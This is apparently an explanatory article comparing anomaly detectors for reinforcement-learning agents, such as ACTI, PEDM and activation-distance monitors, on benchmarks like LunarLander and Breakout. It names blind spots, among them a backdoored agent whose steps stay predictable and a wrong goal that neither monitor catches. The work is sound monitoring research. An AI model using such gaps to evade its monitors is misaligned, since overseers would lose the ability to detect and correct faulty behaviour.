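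Matched-time evaluation can only be used to test detectors, because a deployed agent has no matching normal run to compare with. But an engineer can subtract the average normal score at each step from the agent's score. In the example, this leaves a score of 1.5 for every faulty step and 0 for every normal one, so the AUROC rises from 0.81 to 1. The method suits tasks that always start in the same way, such as a landing, but is harder to apply to a warehouse robot that works all day without a clear starting point.

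### Six environments and a simpler winner

In their later study, Mittag and colleagues built this step-by-step correction into a new detector, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI). It has a forward model $q_f$ and a reverse model $q_r$, which estimates the previous state from the next one. The raw score is the difference between their log-likelihoods:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

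The researchers hoped that moments that are hard to predict in both directions would cancel out. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ is from its normal average at that step and averages the result over the last 20 steps. If the normal average at step 300 is 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an $i_t$ of 3.5 counts as 3 standard deviations.

The researchers compared 15 detectors in six environments: LunarLander, the swinging-arm task Acrobot, three simulated walking or running bodies, and a small version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the whole procedure with each policy, so the results depend much less on the quirks of a single agent. They fixed the severity of the faults before running any detector. The table gives averages over the six environments, except for computing time, which is the median.

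| Detector | AUROC, all severities | AUROC, weakest faults | Delay (steps) | Time per transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.923 | 11.1 | 1.7 µs |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.827 | 12.5 | 222 µs |
| Error of a plain forward model | 0.911 | 0.809 | 11.8 | 0.6 µs |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.780 | 46.4 | 18,439 µs |

ACTI had the highest average, but its central idea, the reverse model, added no measurable benefit. Mittag and colleagues built a simpler version that removed the reverse model but kept the step-by-step correction and the averaging. This version's AUROC was 0.002 higher, which was not a statistically significant difference, and it raised alarms about two steps sooner. It also had a significantly higher area under the precision–recall curve, so they recommend it.

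Most of ACTI's advantage seems to come from how it processes its score. At middle severity, averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, a gain about as large as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM. PEDM uses its raw error at each step, so the same processing might close much of the gap. The step-by-step correction added 0.009 to the AUROC and cut the delay by 16 steps.

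Removing the action from both of ACTI's models lowered the AUROC by only 0.010. Mittag and colleagues suggest that this is because their policies almost always take the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information. In an early trial with one policy and no correction for drift, the benefit of including the action had appeared to be 0.09. Drift also affected ACTI and PEDM, which were among the eight detectors that appeared to find faults in fault-free runs.

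The short delays in the table also need some caution. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of normal scores, which explains how PEDM's delay could be so much shorter than the 272 steps in OOD-RL-Bench. This threshold flags about 5% of normal steps, or 25 in a 500-step episode. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps, so a delay of 12.5 steps is much less impressive than it seems.

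The average score of 0.958 covers only four faults, because the researchers could vary only those four reliably in all six environments. Three altered the recorded observations: sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, and a sudden jump in all readings. The fourth was the stuck control. The average excludes the two faults that were hardest to detect in LunarLander, delayed observations and a change in dynamics for only one action. Both stayed hard to detect in most environments where the researchers could test them. With delayed observations, ACTI had an AUROC of about 0.68 in both LunarLander and Breakout. When the dynamics changed for only one action, ACTI reached 0.89 in Breakout, but no detector exceeded 0.65 in Acrobot.

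### What these results say about activations

Mahalanobis distance did fairly badly in both benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.649 in the first and 0.827 in the second. However, Mittag and colleagues computed it from the recorded observations or transitions. No detector in either benchmark used the policy's features, so these scores are not evidence against measuring distances between activations.

The same formula could give quite different results on the policy's features than on its observations. In LunarLander, a single mean and covariance must cover observations from fast descents, hovering and resting on the ground, and two of the eight readings are contact signals that are always 0 or 1. A normal distribution fits such data poorly. The policy may have learned features that separate these phases, and a monitor such as MDX also groups the features by action and fits each group separately.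 But if the policy has discarded a reading that would have revealed the fault, its features would do worse than the observations.

The benchmarks show that a monitor of policy features is likely to do poorly when the dynamics change but each observation still looks normal. If the policy has no memory, its features depend only on the current observation, so they look normal too. A forward model can detect the change from the first unexpected movement, but a monitor that scores each feature vector separately can detect it only once the agent reaches an unusual state.

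Forward models have the opposite weakness and can miss faults in the policy itself. Suppose a memory error corrupts the policy network, and it starts to fire the wrong engine. The log records the wrong command, and the craft responds to that command as physics requires, so the prediction error stays low. The policy's activations, however, could be far outside their normal range from the first corrupted step. The prediction error would similarly stay low for the backdoored agent that walks into lava, because each of its steps follows predictably from its action.

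| | Distance between policy features | Forward model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The network's hidden activations | A log of observations and actions |
| Extra computation | Small, because the agent already computes the features | Small for compact states, larger for images |
| After the policy is retrained | Refit, because the features change | Often still valid in states the data covered, but recheck the threshold |
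| Sensor fault | Detectable if it changes the features | Detectable if readings stop following from one another |
| Changed dynamics | Detectable once the agent reaches unusual states | Detectable from the first unexpected movement |
| Corrupted policy network | Detectable if it changes the features | Undetectable while the dynamics stay the same |
| Object that the policy ignores | Undetectable if the features omit it | Detectable if it makes the next observation unpredictable |
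| Wrong goal in a familiar setting | Usually undetectable | Usually undetectable |

A practical advantage of forward models is that they can remain usable after the policy is retrained. They estimate the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which depends on the environment and not on the policy. A company that updates its policy every month could keep the same forward model, as long as the new policy doesn't visit states that the old data missed. Some trajectory monitors, such as DEXTER and DEEDEE, lack this advantage because they learn what a normal sequence of observations looks like, and a new policy can change that.

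The differences in computing time in the earlier table matter less than they appear to. A robot that acts 50 times a second has 20,000 microseconds per step, so PEDM's 222 microseconds are negligible. The exception is DEXTER, which needed 117,000 microseconds per transition in Breakout.

### An experiment that needs little new equipment

Finding out which kind of monitor works better requires testing both on the same agent and the same faults. Neither of Mittag and colleagues' benchmarks includes such a test, but there are partial comparisons. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared world-model surprise with RIQN, but this used a different part of the agent. The studies of robot policies compared features with commands, but those policies had learned by imitation.

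*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tested only detectors that measure disagreement among the agent's own outputs, using several networks, dropout, or a variant of dropout that switches off connections instead of units. The benchmark changed physical properties such as gravity and pole length in Cartpole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the Atari game Pong. The best AUROC across many altered versions was 0.993 in Cartpole, for a pole four times its normal length, and 0.727 in Pendulum, so typical results were probably lower. The test was designed around versions in which the agent failed, so it doesn't show how the detectors respond to harmless shifts.

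OOD-RL-Bench would be convenient for the missing experiment because Mittag and colleagues have published the trained policy, and every log contains the eight numbers it takes as input. A researcher can recover the activations by passing the logged observations through the network, without repeating the flights. This works directly for the four faults that affected the running simulation. The other five altered the observations only after the flight, so the policy never responded to them, and those flights would have to be repeated with the fault active.

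The researcher could then compute the same Mahalanobis distance twice, once from the eight readings and once from the policy features, and compare both with PEDM. All three scores should get the same step-by-step correction and averaging, because in the later study this processing mattered about as much as the choice of detector. The researcher should also set the thresholds to allow the same share of false alarms per episode. A fourth monitor could combine a feature distance with a prediction error, since the two should miss different faults.

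Breakout would be a harder and perhaps more useful test than LunarLander. LunarLander's policy receives only eight numbers, so its features can't add much that a good trajectory monitor couldn't compute. In Breakout, Mittag and colleagues used a fixed random formula to compress the game's images into 128 numbers before giving them to the detectors, and PEDM's AUROC there was 0.805, its lowest in the six environments. Replacing those numbers with the features the policy had already learned from the same images, and leaving the rest of the benchmark unchanged, would show whether the policy's features make faults easier or harder to detect.
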